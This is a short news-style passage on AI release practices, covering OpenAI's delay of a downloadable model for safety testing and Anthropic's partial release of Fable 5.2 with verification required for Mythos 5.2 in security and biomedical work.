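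Three months later, in July, OpenAI did delay the release of a model that anyone could download, and Sam Altman said it needed more time for safety tests. The model came out in early August. OpenAI had an unusually strong reason to wait, because it cannot take back a model that people have downloaded. Anthropic has preferred partial releases. In November 2026 it made Fable 5.2 generally available but required users of Mythos 5.2 to go through verification for specialised security and biomedical work, IBTimes UK reported. Both companies were competing with xAI at the time, and Fable 5.2 still went to the top of the rankings.
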